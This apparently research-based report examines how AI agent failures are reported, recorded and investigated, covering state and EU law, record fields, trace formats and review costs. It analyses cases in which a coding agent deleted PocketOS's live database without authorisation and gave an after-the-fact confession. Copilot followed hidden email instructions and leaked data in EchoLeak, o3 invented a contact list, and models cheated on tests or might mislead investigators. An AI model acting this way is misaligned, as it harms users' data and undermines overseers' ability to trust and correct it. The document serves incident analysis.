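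It is also harder to rely on developers for reports when models are freely available, because a developer cannot see what goes wrong once somebody has downloaded a model and runs it privately. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers and the companies that supply tools and harnesses. They also warn that reports will be unreliable without standards for reporting and for analysing incidents afterwards. Some models may have learned in training to mislead testers and investigators, and there is no reliable method for dealing with this.

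Their summary of New York's RAISE Act mentions regular audits, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of Illinois' annual audit in the Act. The summary may be based on an earlier version of the bill, which also had broader incident reporting requirements (Carnegie Endowment (2026)). Their objection to compute thresholds applies to both versions.

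The argument fits the shop's case well, because the damage came from access to a live database and did not require an especially capable model. But it is hard to decide where to set the new threshold. According to Matias and Zhang, companies and individuals had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If every failure counted, a state agency would receive mostly reports of minor ones, such as scripts that crashed on starting. A narrower rule could cover cases in which an agent irreversibly changes other people's data without approval. It would include the shop's deletion but not its near misses.

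### Why companies keep quiet

A company may avoid recording a failure because a court can demand the record. Ralph Losey explains in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that records of the response to one incident can become evidence in the next, because they show what the company knew. If the shop's engineer writes "the reviewer cannot see the employee's request" and the shop changes nothing, a lawyer for the next customer who loses data can use that sentence to show that the shop knew about the problem. Losey also argues that good records can clear a company of exaggerated claims, which is a reason to keep the trace but less of a reason to write a candid account of the company's own mistakes.

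Disclosure can also attract legal attention. After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI might have faced this attention even if it had said nothing, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit. But Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A company can avoid that scrutiny by staying silent if nobody else has noticed its failure.

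Firms may also worry that disclosure could help competitors and attackers. A useful account of the shop's failure, for example, would describe its prompts, its agents' permissions and the missing check. These worries may explain part of the 70-day median delay in Manifold's ledger.

Even without these risks, the company that reports a failure pays the cost, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose a good report costs the shop €3,000 in staff and legal time. The shop also estimates a 5% chance that the report will cost it €100,000 in lost customers and claims, so the expected cost is €8,000. Suppose 500 other shops each have a 2% chance of the same failure, which would cost each of them €20,000, and reading the report would halve that chance. The expected saving is 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 × €20,000, or €100,000, but none of it goes to the shop that reported, because it has already fixed its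 own team.

Nobody has measured how often these reasons keep agent failures out of the records, and the evidence that they do is indirect. Matias and Zhang note that soon after the Hugging Face attack, other AI companies identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The companies may have chosen not to disclose some of these, but others went unreported because nobody had found them.

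The laws can add to the problem. Most of the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. California also requires large frontier developers to send it a quarterly summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

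### Confidential reports and protection from penalties

Companies might report more if the report went to a neutral body that kept their names secret, as NASA does for pilots. Their reports would then do less damage to their reputations and give less help to competitors. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could also anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. Confidentiality would not remove the legal risk, because a court could still demand the original record from the company, and perhaps from the neutral body unless a law protected it. A voluntary scheme would also let companies choose what to report, and reporting would still take staff time. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

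In the EU, reporting an incident with a general-purpose model does not count as admitting wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the AI Office may still fine the provider for what the report reveals. LawAI raises the possibility of a "safe harbour" like aviation's, which would shield the reporter from sanctions. Under a milder version, the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them.

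A safe harbour gives a company a reason to report a failure before anyone else discovers it. But a reckless company could escape punishment by filing a report, which is why the scheme for pilots excludes crimes and accidents. An AI regulator would need similar exceptions, which would remove the protection in the worst cases. A regulator also cannot promise that customers will not sue. LawAI's milder version also requires the AI Office to know that a provider has reported everything, which it could hardly establish from the reports alone.

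Anonymised summaries are meant to pass on lessons without exposing the company. California already publishes an annual summary, but LawAI notes that the state may not share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends confidential alerts to those developers, as well as anonymised public findings that can appear soon after an incident. Engineers could use an alert that a certain harness lets agents skip an approval step, even if it didn't name the company that found the fault, but they would learn almost nothing from an annual total of incidents. Anonymity is fairly weak for companies that train frontier models, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which one was involved.

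### The case for mandatory reports, and the problem of thin ones

A legal duty to report would more directly remove the disadvantage a company faces when it is more open than its rivals. Arnold and Llerena see another reason to require reports, which is that AI companies know more about their products than governments do.

Companies may comply by writing as little as possible. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. OpenAI could have filed a compliant report on the Hugging Face attack without mentioning the signs its staff saw in May and June. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would need to know, including the instructions the agents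 received, how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether similar events had occurred before.

Macrae advised hospitals that a report can be short if somebody then investigates, and investigation is California's main weakness. LawAI finds nothing in SB 53 that allows the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, although other agencies have general powers to investigate. LawAI recommends that the state be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and make developers preserve the evidence for five years. In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom has already asked state agencies to propose changes to the law, including a new definition that would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

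LawAI also wants the definition to rely on observable events, such as an agent getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Developers would have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Such a broad trigger could produce many reports, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest test tasks. Arnold and Llerena offer a partial solution: companies could report most events at regular intervals and send immediate notice only of the most severe, then give details once they have dealt with the emergency.

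Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could then check a company's explanation of a failure against the traces. But full traces can contain customers' data, passwords and working attack methods, so requiring companies to give them to an investigator seems more practical.

The case for a general mandate is weaker for ordinary deployers. A firm with two engineers might spend more on deciding whether a failure must be reported than on fixing it, and no agency could investigate more than a small share of the reports. Requiring reports only for irreversible damage, and letting firms report near misses voluntarily and confidentially, would cost less and still collect some of the more useful cases.

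Any reporting law needs someone to check for missing reports. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The auditors could randomly sample a developer's internal alerts and check which should have led to a report.

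## What a record must contain to explain a failure

A developer can comply with California's law by sending a date and a short description, which are not enough to work out why its agents failed. Ezell and colleagues set out what an explanation would require by adapting aviation accident investigation to AI agents. Aviation investigators trace a chain of causes from a company's practices down to one person's mistake.

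### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use. They include how somebody worded the task, which tools and permissions the agent had, and what it read along the way.
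- **Cognitive errors** occur during the run. The agent overlooks an input, misjudges what it means, chooses a bad course of action, or carries out a good one badly. The label describes visible behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and system and contextual factors make them more likely. The planner at the online shop made an error of understanding when it described the test accounts as accounts without orders. The script's access to the live database was a contextual factor. The reviewer couldn't see the employee's request, which could count as a contextual factor, because the reviewer was missing information, or as a system factor, because the shop built the team that way. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise putting a factor in whichever group helps people find a fix.

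The three groups also show who can act. The shop cannot retrain the planner's model, but it can restrict the script's access and show the reviewer the request. If the record contained only the planner's error, neither repair would be obvious.

### What to report and what to keep

Investigators need three kinds of information to find these causes. For each kind, Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in its report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

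| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, or parts that reveal nothing about users | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, the exact model and system version, harmless settings such as the degree of randomness | Design and training documents, a log of changes for each version, a secure way to run the same version again |
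| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, what access it requires, what data it collects | What the agent did or tried to do, how it got access, the tool's state before, during and after, any errors |

This lets a company warn others without publishing its customers' data or its code, and investigators can see what to ask for. But the second column is useful only while the material exists, so the report should state where the logs are and when the company will delete them.

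A user's prompt mostly helps identify contextual factors, and a change log mostly helps identify system factors. The reasoning text, the agent's actions and the timestamps can help with all three groups of factors, so a company that can save only a little should start with those. Ezell and colleagues note that reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action, so it should be read with some caution.

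### What the public cannot tell about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed the weakness.

The public advisories establish the contextual factor, a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. They also show that Copilot's scaffolding did not block the email's instructions or prevent data from leaving. Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's design, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how these defences failed.

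They know even less about the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. In the first case, Microsoft might need to separate the user's words more clearly from the text of emails. This would do little in the second case, where blocking Copilot from sending data to strangers would be more useful.

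Ezell and colleagues would ask for the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text and the log of changes to the defences. That log would also help show whether the repair stops this type of attack or only the version the researchers demonstrated.

### What a team adds

Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for every model in a system. But complete logs of each agent in a team can still leave out what happened between the agents. In the 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe three reasons people fail to find the agent responsible. The record may be fragmented. It may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to pick out, as the low scores in attribution tests suggest. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. For that last case, a form should let the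 engineer name the whole agent team as the cause.

A record of a team's failure needs five things that a single agent's log may lack.

A record must contain the agents' messages, with the sender and recipient of each. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. An engineer who reads only the message may not see the problem, because nothing in it is false. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend also logging what the recipient inferred. They would prefer agents to fill in a form, so that the recipient, and later the engineer, can see that the airport field is empty.

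A record must show who delegated the task and with what authority. An agent without permission to do something may ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may assume that somebody approved the request. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The second agent's log would show a permitted action, so an engineer can find the fault only by tracing the request back to the person or agent that started it and checking what everyone in the chain was allowed to do.

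**Shared memory before and after.** The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. The file misled them without anyone sending a message about it. A record of who created the file, when, and from what source would have shown that it was not evidence of a real list.

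Every agent's log should include the same **task identifier**, so that an engineer can match entries from different logs. Each running copy of an agent also needs its own identifier, since three copies of a coding agent would otherwise look like one. If a shop's purchasing agent orders from a supplier's sales agent, the order should include the task identifier. Each firm could then find its own records of the exchange without having to show them to the other.

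A record must contain **the version of every model, prompt and tool**. A change to the planner can cause a failure that appears in the reviewer, so the reviewer's version alone may not explain the failure. Investigators can also use the versions to judge whether two agents were likely to make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

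The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues adds a type of failure that these fields may not reveal. Agents can each pursue a sensible goal and together produce a poor result, even inside one company. For example, an agent assigned to cut stock and another assigned to prevent shortages could keep reversing each other's orders. To explain such a failure, the record would need to include each agent's goal as well as its messages.

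Many companies do not yet need to record all of this. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report rarely connected agents on purpose. Their customer-facing systems typically passed a query once, with its full original context, to a specialist agent. For such a system, recording the query, the handoff and the versions may be enough.

### Common trace formats

Companies can combine traces only if their software uses the same names for the same things. The main attempt to set common names is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for data about running software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that contained it.

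OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, calling an agent, running a workflow and using a tool. Other pages cover calls to models and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor, the MCP conventions also include a way to pass a trace's context from one program to the next. This could provide much of what teams need for a shared identifier.

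Under these conventions, the shop's trace would contain a span for the whole workflow and, inside it, spans for the planner, the coder, the reviewer and the script. An engineer could see the order of events, how long each took and how many tokens it used. The standard error fields would be empty because nothing crashed.

The planner's wrong description might be missing too. TrueFoundry notes that capturing content is optional, so the trace includes the text of prompts and messages only if somebody turns this on. It is off by default for good reason, since prompts can contain personal data. But a shop that kept the default would have a trace without the sentence that caused the loss.

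The conventions are also unstable. OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development", and TrueFoundry reported in August 2026 that this was still the case after the conventions moved to their own repository. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so both names remain in use, and a search for one will miss traces that use the other. Some companies use a rival convention, OpenInference, which Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) compares with OpenTelemetry's. A failure database should therefore store the name and version of the convention with each trace.

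Even a stable format would describe only what the software did. Three things an investigator needs are outside its scope:

- **Intent.** A trace may contain the employee's request, but not what a correct result would have looked like.
- **Authority.** It can show that a tool ran, but not whether anybody with the right to approve the action had done so.
- **Harm.** The shop's customers found their accounts missing days after the run had ended.

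A company can add its own fields for these, but other companies will not use the same names. A person will usually have to fill in the fields.

### The PocketOS deletion, field by field

An incident in April 2026 shows how much of such a record outsiders can fill in. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the data, recovered it and then replied in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

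The accounts mention only one agent, so the case cannot test the fields for teams. It is useful because two companies with different interests described the same event. In the table, "known" means both accounts support the entry or another document confirms it, "claimed" means only one party's statement supports it, and "blank" means none of the public accounts consulted contains it.

| Field | Entry | Status |
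|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Friday 24 April 2026, in the afternoon | Date known; exact time blank |
| Agent and model | Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Claimed by Crane |
| Versions and settings | Cursor's version; the model's settings | Blank |
| Request | A routine task in staging, the test environment | Claimed; wording blank |
| Correct result | What the task should have produced | Blank |
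| Standing instructions | Rules from Cursor and from PocketOS, quoted in part | Claimed; full text blank |
| Permissions | A token (access key) for everything in the Railway account | Known |
| Origin of the token | Made for managing web domains; found in an unrelated file | Claimed |
| Narrower tokens | Unavailable, according to Crane; available but poorly signposted, according to Abdelwahab | Claims conflict |
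| Authority to delete | Nobody had asked for a deletion | Claimed by Crane; Abdelwahab agrees |
| Damaging action | One "volumeDelete" command sent to Railway's programming interface (API) | Known |
| Choice of target | How the agent came to use the live volume's identifier | Blank |
| Reasoning before the action | Text the agent produced before sending the command | Blank |
| Messages, delegation, shared memory | Whether a second agent took part | Blank |
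| Safeguards at Railway | The API deleted at once; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo | Known |
| Safeguards in Cursor | Whether the command needed a person's approval | Blank |
| Harm | More than 30 hours of disruption; rental firms missing three months of bookings | Claimed; number of firms and cost blank |
| Recovery | Railway recovered the data | Known; that nothing was missing is claimed |
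| Repair | Railway's API now also allows 48 hours to undo | Claimed by Abdelwahab; changes at PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic blank |
| Earlier similar event | Another Railway customer lost live data through the same command on 13 April | Known from Railway's forum |

A trace and a copy of the settings would fill in most of the blanks. Perhaps the most important is the agent's choice of target volume (a unit of storage, like a disk). If the test and live environments shared one volume, PocketOS needed to separate them. If they had separate volumes and the agent picked up the wrong identifier, a check on the identifier would have been the better repair.

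Even simple fields such as the date need checking. The AI Incident Database holds a press report that dates the event to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane wrote that Saturday about the previous afternoon, so the event happened on Friday, April 24.

The entry on backups would have changed within days. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his explanation. The AI Incident Database's entry, *PocketOS*, mentions the recovery, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still did not mention it in November. A record should therefore give the date of its last revision.

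antjanlaban (2026) reported the event of 13 April in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum. A customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes had deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour safeguard did not apply to the API. The reply has no exact date, so it does not prove that Railway knew of the gap before PocketOS lost its data. The post does not mention an agent, so a database limited to agents would probably leave it out, although it exposed the same API fault eleven days before the PocketOS loss.

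Railway's logs might not show whether an agent was involved. According to Abdelwahab, the API treated the PocketOS request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. If agents had their own credentials, as Reid and colleagues recommend, the host could at least tell them apart from people.

### Why the confession is not evidence of the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this answer as an on-the-record admission by the agent. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the head of a security company called the explanation "revealing". techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database*, a repost of a short news item, was more careful and warned that some details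 came from the chatbot itself.

An agent's answer is evidence for a cause only if the agent would have been less likely to give it if the cause were different. The model wrote this answer after the deletion, when it presumably had the command, the rules and Crane's question to work from. Those are enough to produce a convincing apology, whether or not anything like a guess came before the command. If the agent had copied the wrong identifier from a file, it might have apologised in much the same words.

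An investigator could check parts of the answer, using the log to see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and the system prompt to see whether the rules exist. One rule in the answer prohibits destructive git commands, which change a program's stored history. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so it did not break that rule as written, although it clearly went against the rule's purpose.

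Reasoning text written before the command would be better evidence than the confession, though still not proof. Repeated runs on a copy of PocketOS's setup, with and without one change, such as a label marking the volume as live, would be better still.

The confession also covers only the agent's conduct, omitting that the token could delete anything in the account and that the API acted immediately. A company that accepted the confession as a full explanation might write stricter prompts, whereas Railway's 48-hour delay limits the damage whatever the agent's reasons. The record should still include the confession, with the question that prompted it and a note that the agent wrote it afterwards.

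### A minimum record

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that could help an investigator, seven of them about tools. A team of three agents with five tools each would need 105 entries for the tools alone, and engineers will not enter these by hand after a failure. The OECD's seven mandatory fields are quicker to fill in but would not explain the shop's failure. A short report of the kind Macrae recommends would not be enough by itself either, because an investigator can do little if the prompts have changed and the trace is gone.

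A reasonable compromise is to let software save the details and ask a person only for what software cannot know. When someone opens a record, and before anyone edits a prompt, the software would save:

- the full trace under one task identifier, including the text, sender, recipient and time of every message between agents;
- the version of every model and tool, and a copy of every prompt;
- the permissions each agent had, and the account or token behind each action;
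- any shared files or memory that the agents changed, before and after. This requires the software to keep earlier versions during the run.

The engineer would then answer six questions in a sentence or two each. The shop's answers might be as follows.

| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| What did somebody ask for, and what was the correct result? | Delete the accounts flagged as tests, and no others. |
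| What happened, whom did it harm, and how did we find out? | The script deleted 400 customers' accounts. They complained four days later. |
| Which action did the damage, and who had allowed it? | The coder's script. An engineer had given it access to the live database, and nobody approved the deletion itself. |
| Which check could have stopped it, and why did it not? | The reviewer, but it saw only the planner's version of the request. |
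| What do we think the cause was, how sure are we, and what else could it be? | The planner misdescribed the accounts. We are sure of that, but not of why. The reviewer's missing information may matter more. |
| What have we changed? | The reviewer now sees the original request. A person must approve deletions. |

The questions also apply to a near miss, where the answer to the second is that nobody was harmed. For a script that crashes on its first line, answering only the second and last questions would probably be enough.

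This record leaves out several things that a longer one could provide. Investigators cannot use it to trace a failure to a model's training, because only the developer has the training documents. They also cannot use it to repeat the run exactly, and it contains only the company's own half of any exchange with another firm's agents.

The prose answers are also hard to count. The software can tally dates, tools and versions, but someone would have to read the answers and categorize them before the shop could say how many failures began with a misleading message. The shop can add categories later as long as it keeps the answers.

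The record loses the most when it leaves the company. The shop could remove a few details and send the six answers to a shared database, where another shop could learn that its own reviewer should see the original request. But without the trace, nobody outside the company could check whether the engineer was right about the cause.

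## Running a failure database: volume, review, privacy and cost

An engineer who already knows the cause of a failure can answer the six questions of a minimum record in perhaps 15 minutes. Finding the failure among thousands of ordinary runs and making sure the answers lead to a repair both take much longer.

### From the run to the record

Suppose the online shop starts a failure database, and its agents then report a March refund total of €12,400 instead of €15,900. An engineer sets up the harness once to save the trace while the agents work, but this logging tends to fail wherever the work passes through systems the engineer doesn't control. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems in use, and it lists fragmented logging among the obstacles. Workshop participants also complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data,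 or which AI tools staff used through personal accounts.

Somebody then has to notice that the total is wrong. The run ended without an error, so the shop will probably hear of it from an accountant whose bank statement doesn't match. If the accountant corrects the total by hand and tells nobody, the shop won't detect the failure. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's company-wide incident register from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than software, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. These generative AI services mostly supply models rather than agent teams, and nearly half were still in development or preview, so the share may have fallen since.

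The engineer on duty triages the failure, deciding how urgent it is and who should investigate it. In large companies, the report may go to the wrong team. At Microsoft, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported had to be reassigned to another team, compared with about 9% of those that automatic monitors raised. One reason is that a monitor puts the name of the failing service in the ticket's title. The shop could get a similar benefit by printing the task identifier at the bottom of every report its agents produce, so that the engineer can go straight from the accountant's complaint to the trace. Minor failures are easy to forget at this stage, and Microsoft's low-severity incidents stayed open longest.

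The engineer investigates with the accountant, who knows which date counts for a refund. Investigations often stall because the investigator can't access the evidence. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed a coding agent, Claude Code, as it diagnosed real incidents at a large technology company, and reports that problems with access held the agent up more than problems with reasoning.

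Software can also suggest the cause of a failure. *AgentFixer* (2026) describes two tools that identify a cause, grade the failure's severity and recommend a repair. One reads only the failed trace, and the other compares it with a successful run. For one failed question about a T-shirt order, the first tool attributed the failure to an agent that had produced no output, while the second attributed it to a different agent that had misidentified the task. Both may be right, since a misidentified task could leave the next agent with nothing useful to do. If so, an engineer who copied only one answer into the record would leave out part of the explanation.

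Once the record exists, one person should check whether the database already contains the same failure. A search for similar wording can miss a match, because one engineer may write "coder used the order date" and another "March refunds too low". It can also match different failures that only look alike. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for improving small models in use. After grouping similar failures, the system sends the live model new inputs to confirm that the weakness is systematic. The shop could do the same by asking its agents for the refund totals of several past months. If most are wrong, the reports belong in one entry. That entry should keep the date and trace of every occurrence so that merging doesn't destroy the count.

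### From the record to the repair

Whoever maintains the faulty component has to repair it, and they often stop at the quickest measure that ends the harm. In the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They more often improvised (22.4%) or went back to an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of the incidents went away by themselves. Quick measures are sensible while customers are waiting, and permanent repairs may have followed in some cases. But a record should have separate entries for what stopped the harm and what removed the cause, with a name and a deadline next to the second. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS07-BP02 Establish operational knowledge management systems* lists reviews that produce a report but change nothing as a common mistake.

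An engineer should then turn the failure into a test. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), developers look through traces when debugging an agent but rarely turn what they check into automatic tests, partly because the tools for displaying traces and running tests are separate. Agent tests also have to run many times. If the coder picks the wrong date in 15% of runs, a single run will pass 85% of the time even if nobody has fixed the fault. The shop would need 19 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The test should check the query as well as the total, because a wrong query can produce the right total by luck.

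Old entries eventually describe models and tools that the company no longer uses. AWS recommends a quarterly audit to retire them, but this fails if nobody is responsible for it. Rerunning the tests can make the audit easier. When the shop changes the coder's model, it can rerun the refund test without the stored advice about dates. If the new model passes consistently, the shop can remove the advice and keep the record of the failure.

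### When every failure adds a rule

The easiest way to repair an agent is to add a sentence to its instructions. Two first-hand accounts describe what happened to small teams that relied on this for weeks or months. Both are anecdotal, and each covers a single system, with counts produced by that system's own operators or agents.

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agent roles. Its staff wrote a rule after each failure, and the rulebook kept growing. They had AI models read about 4,000 recorded conversations and classify roughly 1,900 failures that had been detected. In about 91% of them, the agent already had the relevant rule and its context available. A rule was missing in fewer than 3%. The paper concludes that writing another rule would address only a few percent of the problem.

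The rules may still have prevented many failures. In a separate test, the business replayed real failures, and its strongest model repeated the mistake in 9% of replays without the rule and 3% with it. If these rates held in daily work and the rulebook covered 99% of the situations in which an agent could go wrong, then in 10,000 such situations the agents would fail 297 times with a rule and nine times without one. A rule would be present in 97% of failures, even though the rules would have prevented about two-thirds of the failures that would otherwise have occurred. Writing the missing rules would prevent only six more failures. The advice to stop adding rules therefore makes sense for a team whose rulebook is nearly complete, but a new team with few rules could gain a lot from adding them.

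The business also recorded how it caught 19 cases in which an agent redid settled work. A person caught 14, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules caught none. It later published a correction, noting that this method could never have credited the rules, because a rule that works leaves no failure to count. The underlying labels are also weak. In the report's own check, the quoted evidence fully supported the label in only 44% of cases. When the staff ran the same search prompt weeks apart, its sensitivity differed by 30–50%. A company that uses a model to find failures could mistake such a difference in sensitivity for a change in its agents.

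The other account, *The Operator's Manual* (thesynthesisai, 2026), is by an AI agent and describes a system of three agents with one human operator. One agent noted that a missing key was blocking the production of audio files. The audio worked, but agents accepted this note in about 16 later runs over three days, until the operator told one to check the files. A failure database can spread errors in the same way if agents can both write and read it. The system now marks facts as unverified until two agents have checked them independently, and gives facts such as prices an expiry date. An audit found that 85% of the system's stored observations had never been referenced after they were created.

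One of the three agents also kept stating things from memory instead of looking them up. The essay reports 41 instances, continuing through twelve rounds of written warnings. A script was then added to the operator's system to load the relevant files before the agent starts. The essay gives no count for the period afterwards. An agent's explanation of its own mistakes also deserves the same caution as the confession in the PocketOS case.

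Both accounts recommend replacing written warnings with software that runs automatically. The calligraphy business runs its checks when an agent uses a tool. It had warned its agents three times that a web tool invented the contents of PDF files, and ended the problem by blocking the tool from opening them. However, such checks raise false alarms, and only about one in eight alarms from the business's check on new documents was genuine.

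### The cost of reading alarms

Those false alarms determine much of the cost of a database. All the assumptions in the following example are illustrative. An agent team runs *N* = 1,000 tasks a day, and a share *p* = 3% fail. A detector catches a share *d* = 80% of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* = 5% of the good runs. A person needs *t* = 20 minutes to read a flagged trace. The hours of review per day are:

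*N* × [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *t* / 60

Each day, the detector raises 24 true alarms and about 48 false ones, and misses six failures. Reading the alarms takes about 24 hours, which is full-time work for three people every day, including weekends. They would spend two-thirds of that time on runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Assumption changed | Hours a day if halved | Hours a day if doubled |
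|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks (1,000) | 12 | 48 |
| Minutes per alarm (20) | 12 | 48 |
| Good runs wrongly flagged (5%) | 16 | 40 |
| Tasks that fail (3%) | 20 | 32 |
| Failures caught (80%) | 20 | 26, if the detector catches all of them |

A given change in the number of tasks or the minutes per alarm has the largest effect on review time. In practice, the share of good runs wrongly flagged may matter more, because it is the hardest to guess in advance. If only one alarm in eight were genuine, as with the calligraphy business's check, the 24 true alarms would come with 168 false ones, and reviewing them all would take 64 hours a day. At Microsoft, only 11% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms. At that rate, reviewing the true and false alarms would take nine hours a day. But one of Microsoft's monitors sounds when more than 4% of calls to a service fail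 within an hour, which is much easier to judge than whether an agent answered a question correctly.

Storage costs much less than review. At 2 MB per trace, the team produces 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. Keeping a year of traces would cost about $15 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, while each day's 24 hours of review would cost $1,200 at an assumed $50 an hour.

The 2 MB figure is also a guess. Huo and colleagues report that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, which is about 400 KB of English text. But an agent normally sends its model the whole history again at every step. If the logger saves each of these inputs in full, a 40-step run that reaches 100,000 tokens takes up about 8 MB. Saving the repeated text only once would avoid most of that storage.

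Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that a large bank, by contrast, could not afford to retain and process every step its agents take. At a million tasks a day, storing a year of traces would cost nearly $15,000 a month at the assumed price, and software that makes traces searchable usually costs considerably more than storage alone. Review would require about 3,000 people.

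### Severity tiers and samples

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky work heavily and other work lightly. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit where Srikumar leads AI safety work, suggests sorting work by how serious a failure would be, whether anybody could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember earlier sessions. Deleting records, sending messages and making payments count as irreversible.

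Suppose 10% of the team's tasks can have irreversible effects, and alarms are spread evenly over all tasks. A person reads every alarm from those risky tasks, one in ten alarms from the other tasks, and ten randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm.

| Reading | Runs a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms from risky tasks | 7 | 2.4 |
| One in ten of the other alarms | 6 or 7 | 2.2 |
| Random runs without an alarm | 10 | 3.3 |
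| Total | About 24 | About 8 |

One person could do this, but would read only about five of the 24 failures that the detector catches each day. That is acceptable for failures that repeat, because a low-risk failure that happens once a day has only about an 8% chance of going unread for a whole month. A low-risk failure that happens only once will probably never reach the database. The random runs would reveal only about two missed failures a month, but without them the shop could not tell whether its detector was getting worse.

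The sampling rate has to suit the volume. Srikumar and Nguyen mention network monitoring, which may log one packet of data in a thousand. At 1,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean reading one run a day.

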